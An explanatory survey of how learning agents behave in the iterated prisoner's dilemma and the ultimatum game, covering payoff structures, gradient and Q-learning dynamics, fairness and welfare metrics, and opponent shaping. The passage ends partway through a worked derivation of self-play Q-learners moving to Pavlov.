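# Cooperation and Fair Division Among Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Ultimatum Game

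## The two games and the agents that learn to play them

The prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game are two-player games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player decides whether to cooperate or take advantage of the other. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, neither gets anything. Economists and psychologists have run experiments with people playing both games for decades. Machine learning researchers use them to study how two programs end up behaving when each keeps adjusting its behaviour to earn more. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022), for instance, compares several learning methods on both games.

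### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the RAND Corporation, devised the Prisoner's Dilemma around 1950 and persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells, and either can go free by confessing if the other stays silent. In the abstract form, each player picks "cooperate" or "defect" without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's first.

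| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. Two players who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

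Repetition lets a player answer a defection in later rounds, but this changes the problem only if no round is known to be the last. In a known last round, both players defect because there are no later rounds to affect. Their choices in the round before then can't affect what follows either, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) therefore normally has no fixed last round. Instead, each round counts γ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it makes little mathematical difference whether γ stands for impatience or for the probability that another round follows. If γ is that probability, γ = 0.9 means a game of ten rounds on average.

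Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, define the value of a game to a player as the expected size of

V = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the player's payoffs in successive rounds. The factor 1 − γ puts the sum back on the scale of a single round, so that endless mutual cooperation is worth 3 and endless mutual defection 1.

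### Strategies that remember one round

A strategy for the IPD can depend on the whole history of play, but much of the research on learning agents uses memory-one policies, which depend only on the previous round. Such a policy has five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. If both players use memory-one policies, the probability of each result in the next round depends only on the result of the current one, and V can be computed exactly by solving a small set of linear equations, without simulating play. The table shows three well-known strategies in this form. "CD" means that the player cooperated and the other defected.

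| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pavlov | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The strategy became famous when it scored highest in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, the second with 63 entrants. But its ranking depends on which strategies it plays against, and it finished fourteenth of fifty in the closest re-run of those tournaments, about twenty-five years later.

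Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates when both players made the same move last round and defects otherwise. This means the player repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 and changes one that earned 1 or 0 (University of Helsinki lecture notes, 2011). Pavlov and tit-for-tat differ most after a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on. Two Pavlov players both defect once and then return to cooperation. But a Pavlov player facing someone who always defects cooperates every second round and gets 0 each time.

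Whether it pays to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player depends on γ. At any moment such a player is about to cooperate or about to defect, and a best reply needs only one fixed move for each of these situations. That leaves three courses to compare: cooperating throughout, defecting throughout, and defecting and cooperating by turns. Cooperating throughout earns 3 in every round, a discounted total of 3/(1 − γ). Permanent defection earns 5 once and 1 ever after, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

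3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which gives γ ≥ 1/2.

Alternation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a total of 5/(1 − γ²). Cooperation matches it when

3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, which gives γ ≥ 2/3.

Deterring alternation takes a higher γ than deterring permanent defection, so cooperating is a best reply to tit-for-tat only when γ is at least 2/3. At γ = 0.6, for example, cooperation yields 3 per round, permanent defection 2.6 and alternation about 3.13. *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) makes the general point that a player who is unlikely to meet the other again does better to defect right away.

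Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game when γ is at least 2/3. Two permanent defectors are also in equilibrium, at any γ, so the list of equilibria cannot by itself predict whether learners will cooperate. If one tit-for-tat player defects once by mistake, the strategy directs the other to retaliate. Because each copies the other, the retaliator then earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Cooperating despite the mistake would earn 3 in every round, which by the inequality above is better whenever γ exceeds 2/3. A self-interested player would therefore rather not carry out the threat that sustains cooperation. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if each player's plan remains a best reply from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Tit-for-tat generally fails that test.

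### The ultimatum game

Threats of this kind matter even more in the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and two colleagues introduced in 1982. In its general form the proposer may offer any share of the money. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, reduced it to a binary version suited to learning agents. The proposer, player A, has $10 and offers either a fair split of $5 each or an unfair split with $8 for A and $2 for the responder, player B. B always accepts the fair split. One number then describes each player: p_fair, the probability that A offers the fair split, and p_accept, the probability that B accepts an unfair one. The expected payoffs are

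V_A = 5p_fair + 8(1 − p_fair)p_accept

V_B = 5p_fair + 2(1 − p_fair)p_accept

The first term covers fair offers and the second covers unfair offers that B accepts. Refused offers add nothing.

An unfair offer earns A $8 × p_accept on average, and a fair one earns $5 for certain. A therefore does better with the fair split when p_accept is below 5/8, and is indifferent at exactly 5/8. B gains $2 from accepting an unfair offer and nothing from refusing it, so V_B rises with p_accept if A ever makes unfair offers. Otherwise, p_accept has no effect on V_B.

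This produces two kinds of Nash equilibrium. In one, A always makes the unfair offer and B always accepts it, so A earns 8 and B earns 2. In the other, A always offers the fair split and both earn 5. There is one equilibrium of this second kind for each value of p_accept, the probability that B would accept an unfair offer, from 0 to 5/8.

Only the unfair equilibrium is subgame perfect. The fair ones depend on B's threat to refuse a $2 offer that A never makes. If A did make that offer, B would get $2 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so a proposer who knows that B cares only about money can ignore the threat. When the proposer may offer any amount, the same reasoning leads to the smallest positive offer, which the responder accepts.

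### How people play it

Human players behave very differently from this prediction. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) summarizes several meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many experiments. The mean offer is 41.5% of the sum, and the most common offer is half. Fewer than 4% of offers give the responder a tenth or less. Responders refuse 16% of all offers. The refusal rate falls roughly in a straight line as the offer grows, from most of the smallest offers to few of those that reach half.

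The unfair offer in the binary game is 20% of the sum, and most people refuse offers of that size or smaller, according to the working paper *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis that Cochard and colleagues later published. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) reproduces figures from one experiment with $10 in which responders accepted 96% of $5 offers and 27% of $2 offers. Because 27% is far below 5/8, even a proposer who cares only about money should share equally with such responders. The fair offer brings in $4.80 on average and the unfair one $2.16. Some human generosity in this game is probably prudence of this sort, since offers become smaller when experimenters take away the recipient's right to refuse.

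Practice does not bring people closer to the theory either. *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) pools data from seven papers in which subjects played repeatedly with changing partners. It finds that responders accept high offers more often and low offers less often as they gain experience.

### Learning by gradient steps

A learning agent starts with an arbitrary strategy and changes it based on its payoffs. Commonly, the strategy is represented by a set of adjustable numbers, or parameters, and the agent calculates the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each parameter would affect its payoff. The agent then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that raises its payoff and repeats the calculation. A parameter θ can take any value, so the logistic function σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) converts it into a probability between 0 and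 1.

In the binary ultimatum game each player has a single parameter, and the gradients that Hutter derives work out as

for A: (5 − 8p_accept) × p_fair(1 − p_fair)

for B: 2(1 − p_fair) × p_accept(1 − p_accept)

The product at the end of each line comes from the logistic function and makes each probability change slowly when it is close to 0 or 1. If both probabilities start at one half, both gradients equal 0.25, so the first step raises p_fair and p_accept by the same small amount. B's gradient is positive everywhere, so this type of responder only learns to accept more, unlike the experienced human subjects. A's gradient turns negative once p_accept passes 5/8. Because p_accept never decreases, p_fair then falls towards 0, and the fall only takes longer if p_fair is higher when it begins.

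In the IPD the same procedure moves five parameters at once, one for each probability in a memory-one policy. Lee and colleagues write the step as

φ_new = φ_old + α∇V

where φ stands for the five parameters, ∇V for the gradient of the agent's own value, and α for the step size. An agent that follows this rule is a naive learner. It computes the gradient as if the other player's policy were going to stay where it is, although the other player is usually taking a step of its own at the same moment. Opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its steps for their effect on what the other will learn, starts from this omission.

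### Learning by trial and error

To take an exact gradient step an agent has to know the payoff formula and the other player's current policy. Q-learning, a method that Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe as a mainstream choice in this field, requires only the agent's own experience. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s. The entry estimates the total discounted payoff from taking that action now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. In an IPD where the situation is the result of the previous round, there are four situations and two actions, hence eight entries. After each round the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

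Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the payoff received, s′ is the new situation, and the "max" term is the highest entry for s′. The learning rate α sets how much of the old estimate the new evidence replaces. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it picks at random, since otherwise it might never discover that a neglected action has a higher payoff.

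If the opponent always plays tit-for-tat and γ = 0.9, we can calculate by hand the values the entries should converge to. After a round of mutual cooperation, cooperating again is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting once and then cooperating yields 5, then 0, and then a return to mutual cooperation, which totals 5 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. Cooperating is worth just over 2% more, so an agent whose estimates are still rough can easily rank the two actions in the wrong order. Learning is harder against a second learner, because the true value of each action shifts whenever the other agent changes its behaviour.

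### Making a surplus and dividing one

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma the two players together receive 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Learners that settle on mutual defection lose two thirds of what they could have had. The corresponding sum for the binary ultimatum game is

V_A + V_B = 10 × [p_fair + (1 − p_fair)p_accept]

or $10 times the probability that the players agree. An accepted 8/2 split pays out exactly as much as a 5/5 split, and only a refusal destroys money. Two learners can therefore reach the highest possible total in the ultimatum game while one of them takes four fifths of it. Division plays some part in the IPD too, since one player may defect more often than the other and come out ahead. In the main, however, the IPD tests whether two learners create a surplus at all, and the ultimatum game tests who gets it.

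## How cooperation, total payoff and fairness are measured

The obvious score for a program that learns alone is its own payoff. No single number is enough for several programs with partly conflicting interests, as Perolat, Beattie and colleagues argued in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). In their experiment, agents learned to gather apples, which grew back only where enough other apples remained nearby. The total harvest at first fell to less than half of what the agents had gathered when moving at random. It later recovered, largely because the agents had learned to knock one another out of the game for 25 steps at a time, which left fewer of them picking. Judged by the total alone, this recovery would have looked like cooperation.

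### Payoff to one player

The normalised discounted return is the V of the previous section, (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of a player's payoffs. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, the first work to make explicit use of opponent shaping, report their results in this form. The other common choice is reward per round, the plain average over T rounds:

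(r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1)) / T

Discounted returns and per-round averages differ in how much the opening rounds count. When tit-for-tat meets a permanent defector, the tit-for-tat player earns 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, while the defector earns 5 and then 1 in every later round. At γ = 0.9 their discounted returns are 0.9 and 1.4. Over 20 rounds their averages are 0.95 and 1.2. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (Clifton and Riché, working draft, June 2020) uses the average over an infinite run. By that measure both players get exactly 1, because the first round has no effect on the average.

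For agents that are still learning, the average also depends on which part of the learning period it covers. Lee and colleagues trained their agent on discounted value but scored it on undiscounted reward over 50 matches of 20 rounds, with an update after each match. When two copies of the agent played each other, both cooperated in 93.4% of all rounds and 99.8% of the final ones. The lower figure includes the time they took to learn. The score is a player's own reward, not its lead over the opponent, so winning by 2.10 to 1.30 scores lower than mutual cooperation at 3 each.

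### Payoff to the pair

Let V₁ and V₂ be the two players' payoffs, averaged in any of these ways. Four measures combine them.

| Measure | Formula for two players |
|---|---|
| Total payoff | V₁ + V₂ |
| Worse-off player's payoff | min(V₁, V₂) |
| Nash product | (V₁ − d₁)(V₂ − d₂) |
| Equality index | 1 − \|V₁ − V₂\| / [2(V₁ + V₂)] |

Economists call the total the utilitarian standard and the worse-off player's payoff the egalitarian one. The Nash product comes from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. In its formula, d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs, which the players get if they fail to agree. Both are 0 in the ultimatum game. In the IPD the natural choice is the payoff from mutual defection, which is 1 each. The Nash product is useful when the players' payoffs are in different units. Doubling all of one player's payoffs doubles every product, so the ranking of outcomes stays the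 same, whereas a ranking by total can reverse.

The equality index is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. For N agents with returns R₁ to R_N, Perolat and colleagues define it as

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses the same formula, and *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) lists it among the field's usual social metrics. With two players, the double sum includes the gap between them twice, so the formula simplifies to the shorter form in the table.

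By the formula above, a group in which one of N agents takes everything scores 1/N, although *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) gives the value for this case as 0. Two players with non-negative payoffs therefore score at least 0.5, so a score of 0.7 is closer to the bottom of the range than to the top.

### Six outcomes compared

The next table applies the four measures to three outcomes from each game. In the IPD, two players get average payoffs of 4 and 1 if, for example, the first defects while the second cooperates in 60% of rounds, both cooperate in 30% and both defect in 10%.

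| Outcome | Total | Worse-off player | Nash product | Equality index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPD: 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| IPD: 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| IPD: 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ultimatum: 5, 5 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| Ultimatum: 8, 2 | 10 | 2 | 16 | 0.7 |
| Ultimatum: 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Total payoff is the same for the fair and unfair splits, while the other three measures are all higher for 5/5. In the IPD, the equality index is 1 for mutual defection as well as for mutual cooperation, because two players who both do badly are still equal. The worse-off player's payoff and the Nash product are the same for payoffs of 4 and 1 as for payoffs of 1 and 1, because the second player gains nothing over mutual defection in either case, even though the first player gains 3 in the former.

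When an offer is refused, both players get nothing and the equality index becomes zero divided by zero. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) avoids this by adding a small positive number to the denominator of the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is then 0 when nobody has anything and the equality index is 1, so a pair that never agreed on a split would get a perfect score for fairness.

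### Negative payoffs and averages

Much of the research on learning agents writes the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma as negative numbers. Foerster and colleagues use −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for the partner. If one player defects alone, the gap is 3 and the total is −3, so the equality index is

1 − 3/(2 × −3) = 1.5

which is higher than the score for perfect equality. Adding 3 to every payoff changes nobody's incentives, but it turns the same outcome into 3, 0 with an index of 0.5. Adding another 100 brings the index to 0.99. The index is meaningful only if zero is a real quantity, such as no money or no apples, and the numbers in a prisoner's dilemma usually have no such zero.

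The equality index can also be misleading when some players' returns are positive and others' are negative. In the games of Hughes and colleagues, an apple is worth 1, and a player can give up 1 to reduce another player's return by 50, so a return can be negative. Two players with returns of 10 and −9 would have an equality index of −8.5.

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) measures fairness as −|V₁ − V₂|, where V₁ and V₂ are the two players' payoffs. The measure is highest, at 0, when the payoffs are equal, and it stays the same when both shift by the same amount. Mutual defection therefore gets the best possible score, so the paper pairs fairness with total payoff. Its "fairness-mediated" learner mostly tries to reduce the difference when payoffs are far apart and to raise the total when they are close. If both players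 start out defecting, their payoffs are already equal, so only the aim of raising the total leads the learner to try cooperating.

Averaging payoffs across training runs before computing the equality index can hide inequality. Suppose that half of all runs end with payoffs of 4 for the first player and 1 for the second, and the other half end with the reverse. Each player's mean payoff is 2.5, which gives an index of 1, although the index is 0.7 in every run. Researchers therefore need to compute the index for each run and then average. Within a run, the index should use each player's return from the whole game, as Perolat and colleagues define it, because two players who take turns exploiting each other have an index of 0.5 in each round but end up with equal total payoffs.

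Fairness can also be part of what an agent wants. Hughes and colleagues build on an economic model of inequity aversion in which, for two players, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where α is the dislike of having less than the other player and β the dislike of having more. A responder offered $2 of $10 gets 2 − 6α by accepting and 0 by refusing, and so refuses if α is above 1/3. A proposer who expects every offer to succeed prefers the fair split only if 8 − 6β is below 5, which means β above 1/2. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those values the responder would refuse, and the proposer would share equally only because of that. Results from such agents are comparable with those from selfish ones only if the researcher scores both on money and leaves the added terms out.

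### Same payoff, different strategy

Two players who always cooperate earn 3 points each per round, and so do two tit-for-tat players. Payoffs can't distinguish the two pairs, but a player who always defects would average 5 points a round against an unconditional cooperator and only slightly more than 1 against a tit-for-tat player. Researchers therefore have to examine the strategies as well as the payoffs.

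When agents use memory-one policies, researchers can compare the five probabilities in each policy with those of tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues report that over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners had a 20.8% probability of playing tit-for-tat, against 81.0% for pairs using their shaping rule. The 20.8% figure can't be the share of runs that ended in cooperation, because the naive learners' mean return would then have been at least −1.79. It was −1.98, almost exactly the return from mutual defection. Permanent defection matches tit-for-tat in two of the five probabilities, which may partly explain the 20.8% figure.

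Two players who always cooperate never reach CD, DC or DD. Their probabilities for those cases don't affect their payoffs, so learning doesn't move those probabilities towards tit-for-tat or away from it. Players can therefore earn high payoffs without a clean tit-for-tat policy. For instance, the learning method of Willi and colleagues reaches a nearly optimal total in the IPD with a policy that only roughly resembles tit-for-tat.

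A strategy stored in a large neural network has no such list of probabilities, so researchers instead watch how it plays against fixed opponents. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, use three scores. SelfMatch is what a strategy earns against itself. Safety is what it earns against a permanent defector, minus what a defector would earn in its place. IncentC is how much more a partner earns by always cooperating with it than by always defecting. For the IPD with γ = 0.9, the scores are as follows.

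| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| Pavlov | 3 | −0.53 | −0.11 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Three of the four strategies have the same SelfMatch score, but only tit-for-tat gives its partner a higher payoff for cooperating than for defecting. Pavlov narrowly fails to do this because a permanent defector alternates between earning 5 and 1 against it. That averages 3, the same as cooperation, and because the 5 comes first, the defector's total is never lower than a cooperator's.

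### Exploitability

Testing a strategy against only two fixed opponents can miss a weakness that a third would reveal. At γ = 0.6, for example, tit-for-tat has a positive IncentC score, but a partner does better by alternating between defection and cooperation than by always cooperating. Measuring exploitability requires searching for the opponent that does best against a strategy, then checking both players' payoffs.

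If the agent keeps learning, an opponent may also exploit how it learns. Lee and colleagues trained such opponents, or exploiters, in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Each exploiter could see the agent's current policy and chose its own after the agent had updated. Adding the exploiters to the agent's training lowered the agent's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144.

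In matching pennies, the agent loses whatever the exploiter gains. In the IPD, both players can do well. For example, the best response to tit-for-tat at γ = 0.9 is to cooperate, and both players then earn 3. A high payoff for the best-responding opponent therefore does not mean the agent was harmed, and the relevant measure is the agent's own payoff against that opponent. This payoff is 3 for tit-for-tat and 0 for unconditional cooperation.

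The strength of a test of whether a learning rule can be exploited depends on how widely it searches for exploiters. Foerster and colleagues tested their shaping rule against a more elaborate version designed to anticipate it. Payoffs in their game were negative, and two players using the ordinary rule earned −1.04 each. A player who switched to the elaborate version earned less, −1.17. This shows only that one kind of exploiter failed, and they left opponents that search more widely to future work.

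In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, a later version of their 2020 work, Clifton and Riché tested their agent against a partner built to exploit it. The agent checks statistically whether its partner's moves fit those of a cooperative learner, and punishes the partner if they don't. The exploiter simulated this check and defected whenever it expected to pass. In the IPD, the pair still settled on the payoffs with the highest total, which Clifton and Riché suggest happened because the exploiter came to anticipate punishment.

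### When reasonable standards disagree

Mutual cooperation in the IPD gives the highest total, the highest payoff to the worse-off player and the highest Nash product. Agents that aim at any of these standards will therefore try to reach the same outcome. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) argues that this makes the IPD an unusually easy case. It uses Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones. If they choose differently, both get 0. In the asymmetric version, the payoffs are 4 and 1 if both choose Bach and 2 each if both choose Stravinsky. The players could also pick the concert by tossing a coin that both can see.

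| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Worse-off player | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared coin toss | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Choosing Bach maximises the total payoff. Choosing Stravinsky equalises the payoffs and also gives the worse-off player the most. Tossing the coin maximises the Nash product. If the coin picks Bach with probability p, the expected payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p. Their product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is highest at p = 1/2.

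Stastny and colleagues require a welfare standard to be impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names doesn't change how it evaluates an outcome. No impartial standard ranks payoffs of (1, 11) above (15, 10). In a symmetric game, where every possible pair of payoffs is also possible with the players reversed, a fair coin toss is acceptable under all impartial standards. In an asymmetric game, impartial standards can rule out some outcomes but still differ on the rest. If one player's agent maximises the total payoff and the other's equalises payoffs, the first goes to Bach and the second to Stravinsky, and both get 0, the worst result by either standard.

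To test this, they built agents that maximise a chosen welfare standard and punish a partner who defects from it. They paired agents from separate training runs and gave the full score to any outcome that was best by at least one of the standards in use. In the IPD, the pairs typically cooperated. In the asymmetric games, scores fell slightly when both agents had the same standard and sharply when their standards differed. Agents trained with the shaping rule of Foerster and colleagues, which has no explicit welfare standard, also failed in some pairings because different training runs had settled on different efficient outcomes.

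One remedy is to give an agent several acceptable standards and let it switch when its partner seems to follow a different one. In the experiments, this prevented the clash whenever the two agents shared at least one standard. But it also made the flexible agent exploitable, because a partner that accepts only its favourite standard will get that standard.

The other remedy is for the agents' owners to agree on a standard in advance. Clifton and Riché look for a learning equilibrium, a pair of learning algorithms such that neither owner would gain by deploying a different one. There are usually many such equilibria, and the owners can coordinate on one by choosing a welfare standard together. Clifton and Riché consider the choice of standard an ethical judgement for the owners. Agreeing is harder if the owners don't know each other's true payoffs, and each may have reason to misstate their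 own.

A similar clash can occur in the binary ultimatum game. A proposer who cares only about the total payoff has no reason to prefer a 5/5 split to 8/2. If this proposer offers 8/2 to a responder who wants to minimise the gap between payoffs, the responder refuses, because both players then get nothing and their payoffs are equal. A responder who wants to maximise the worse-off player's payoff would accept the same offer, because accepting raises that payoff from $0 to $2.

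## Independent learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Two naive learners that start the IPD with random policies usually end up defecting on each other, as Foerster and colleagues found with the naive pairs they used as a control. But some pairs of independent Q-learners come to cooperate without any shaping, and in one setting they provably do so.

### Why gradient steps lead to defection

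Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and two players, A and B. Suppose A cooperates half the time whatever happens, while B cooperates with probability a after A cooperates and b after A defects. If A cooperates in some round instead of defecting, A gives up 2 if B is cooperating in that round and 1 if B is defecting. The average cost is 1 + (a + b)/2. In return, B's chance of cooperating in the next round goes up by a − b. B's cooperation is worth 3 to A in a round where A cooperates and 4 in a round where A defects, so 3.5 on average. Cooperating therefore pays only if

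3.5γ(a − b) > 1 + (a + b)/2

An untrained policy typically has all its probabilities near one half, so a − b is close to 0 and A loses about 1.5 each time it cooperates. For the condition to hold at γ = 0.9, a B that cooperates half the time overall would have to be at least 48 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. If a and b are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the condition holds about one time in seven.

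Even a partner who reciprocates may soon stop. Suppose B starts with a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. The left side is then 1.575 and the right side 1.5, so A gains slightly by cooperating more. But A's moves don't depend on B's, so B loses 1.5 whenever it cooperates and gets nothing back. B's gradient therefore lowers both probabilities. Because of the logistic function, b falls more slowly as it nears 0, while a falls quickly through the middle of the range. If A's policy doesn't change, b is about 0.14 by the time a reaches 0.5. The left side is then 1.14 and the right side 1.32, so A also does better by defecting. Once a is below 0.38, the condition fails even if b is 0.

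Reciprocity is also hard to relearn. In a memory-one policy, the gradient for each probability is proportional to how often the situation it applies to occurs. When A has almost stopped cooperating, B's response to cooperation hardly affects B's payoff, so learning hardly changes that response.

Such learners can also reach equilibria other than mutual defection. McAvoy and colleagues, whose baseline is also two selfish learners with random memory-one strategies, list four types of symmetric equilibrium: both players cooperate, both defect, they alternate, or both play "equalizers", which fix the other player's payoff whatever that player does. Random starting strategies make defection more likely because the two players rarely both reciprocate enough.

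### Early experiments with Q-learning

Researchers had the same difficulty with trial-and-error learners long before opponent shaping. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) trained various Q-learners against tit-for-tat and against each other. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but they had much more trouble with another learner, whose behaviour kept changing. The agents that did best had access to more past rounds, stored their estimates in tables instead of neural networks, and explored for longer.

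In *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, Waltman and Kaymak (2006) report that agents without memory of past rounds always learned to defect, but prove that this isn't inevitable, even though such agents can't punish a defection. Their agents use a learning rate of 1, so the estimate Q for each action is the last payoff from that action. They explore by the Boltzmann rule, which chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ). The temperature τ is close to 0, so the agents rarely pick the action with the lower estimate.

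With the usual payoffs, two defectors have estimates of 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. If one of them cooperates by chance, it gets 0 again and goes back to defecting. Only if both cooperate in the same round, which has a probability of about e^(−2/τ), do both get 3 and carry on. Two cooperators have estimates of 3 and 1, and a lapse by either one, also with a probability of about e^(−2/τ), is enough to bring defection back. Write T for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. Waltman and Kaymak's condition for lasting cooperation is

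R − P > 2(P − S)

The usual payoffs make the two sides equal, and the pair then cooperates one third of the time. If the agents instead explore by picking an action at random with a small probability ε, they always end up in mutual defection. This is because all accidents are now equally likely, and leaving mutual defection still takes two at once, while leaving cooperation takes only one.

This result is less clear-cut at lower learning rates. Waltman and Kaymak ran 50 simulations at each learning rate with payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0. After 500,000 rounds, pairs using the ε rule were cooperating in 48 runs at a learning rate of 0.05, in 30 at 0.2, and in none at 1. With payoffs of 10, 6, 3 and 0, no pair cooperated under either rule. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dolgopolov proves that a wide class of such algorithms always converges to one of two states, depending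 on the learning rate and the payoffs.

When players without memory cooperate, they aren't reciprocating, because each would earn more by defecting. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, find similar cooperation in a one-round game and attribute it to insufficient exploration. It disappears when the players explore enough.

### From constant defection to Pavlov

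Agents that remember one round can learn more stable behavior. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) proves that a Q-learner playing against itself can move from always defecting to Pavlov, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy.

Pavlov has to be worth keeping once learned. A player who defects once against a Pavlov partner gains T − R in that round. Both then defect in the next round, which costs R − P, and after that both cooperate again. Defecting doesn't pay if

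γ > (T − R)/(R − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the fraction is exactly 1, so no discount factor is high enough and the theorem doesn't apply. The same is true of the payoffs 0, −1, −2 and −3 that Foerster and colleagues used. Part of the apparent conflict between studies where independent learners defect and studies where they cooperate therefore comes from the payoffs. Bertrand and colleagues used a much milder dilemma, in which defecting on a cooperator earned only 0.2 more than cooperating, while mutual cooperation earned 1.6 more than mutual defection. This puts the threshold at 0.125, below their γ of 0.6.

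In a numerical example of the proof, the reward for mutual cooperation is 4 instead of 3 and γ = 0.6, so the threshold is 1/3. The agent doesn't explore at first, the previous round was mutual defection, and every estimate favours defecting. The four estimates that matter start as follows.

| Previous round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected (DD) | 4 | 6 |
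| Both cooperated (CC) | 8 | 9 |

**Defection.** Both players defect in every round, so the agent corrects only one entry:

Q(DD, D) ← (1 − α)Q(DD, D) + α[P + γQ(DD, D)]

Q(DD, D) falls from 6 towards P/(1 − γ) = 2.5, the true value of defecting forever. Once it drops below Q(DD, C), which is still at its initial value of 4, the agent starts to cooperate after mutual defection. This switch requires Q(DD, C) to start above P/(1 − γ), so the agent must initially overestimate the value of cooperating there.

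**Lose-shift.** The agent now cooperates after mutual defection but still defects after mutual cooperation. Because both players do this together, they alternate between the two, and the agent corrects two entries in turn:

Q(CC, D) ← (1 − α)Q(CC, D) + α[P + γQ(DD, C)]

Q(DD, C) ← (1 − α)Q(DD, C) + α[R + γQ(CC, D)]

If this went on forever, Q(CC, D) would approach (P + γR)/(1 − γ²), which is about 5.3. It starts at 9, so it eventually falls below 8, and the agent begins to cooperate after mutual cooperation too. The proof requires Q(CC, C) to start above 5.3 and Q(DD, C) below it. It also requires Q(DD, D) to start below Q(CC, C), which keeps the agent cooperating after mutual defection in the meantime.

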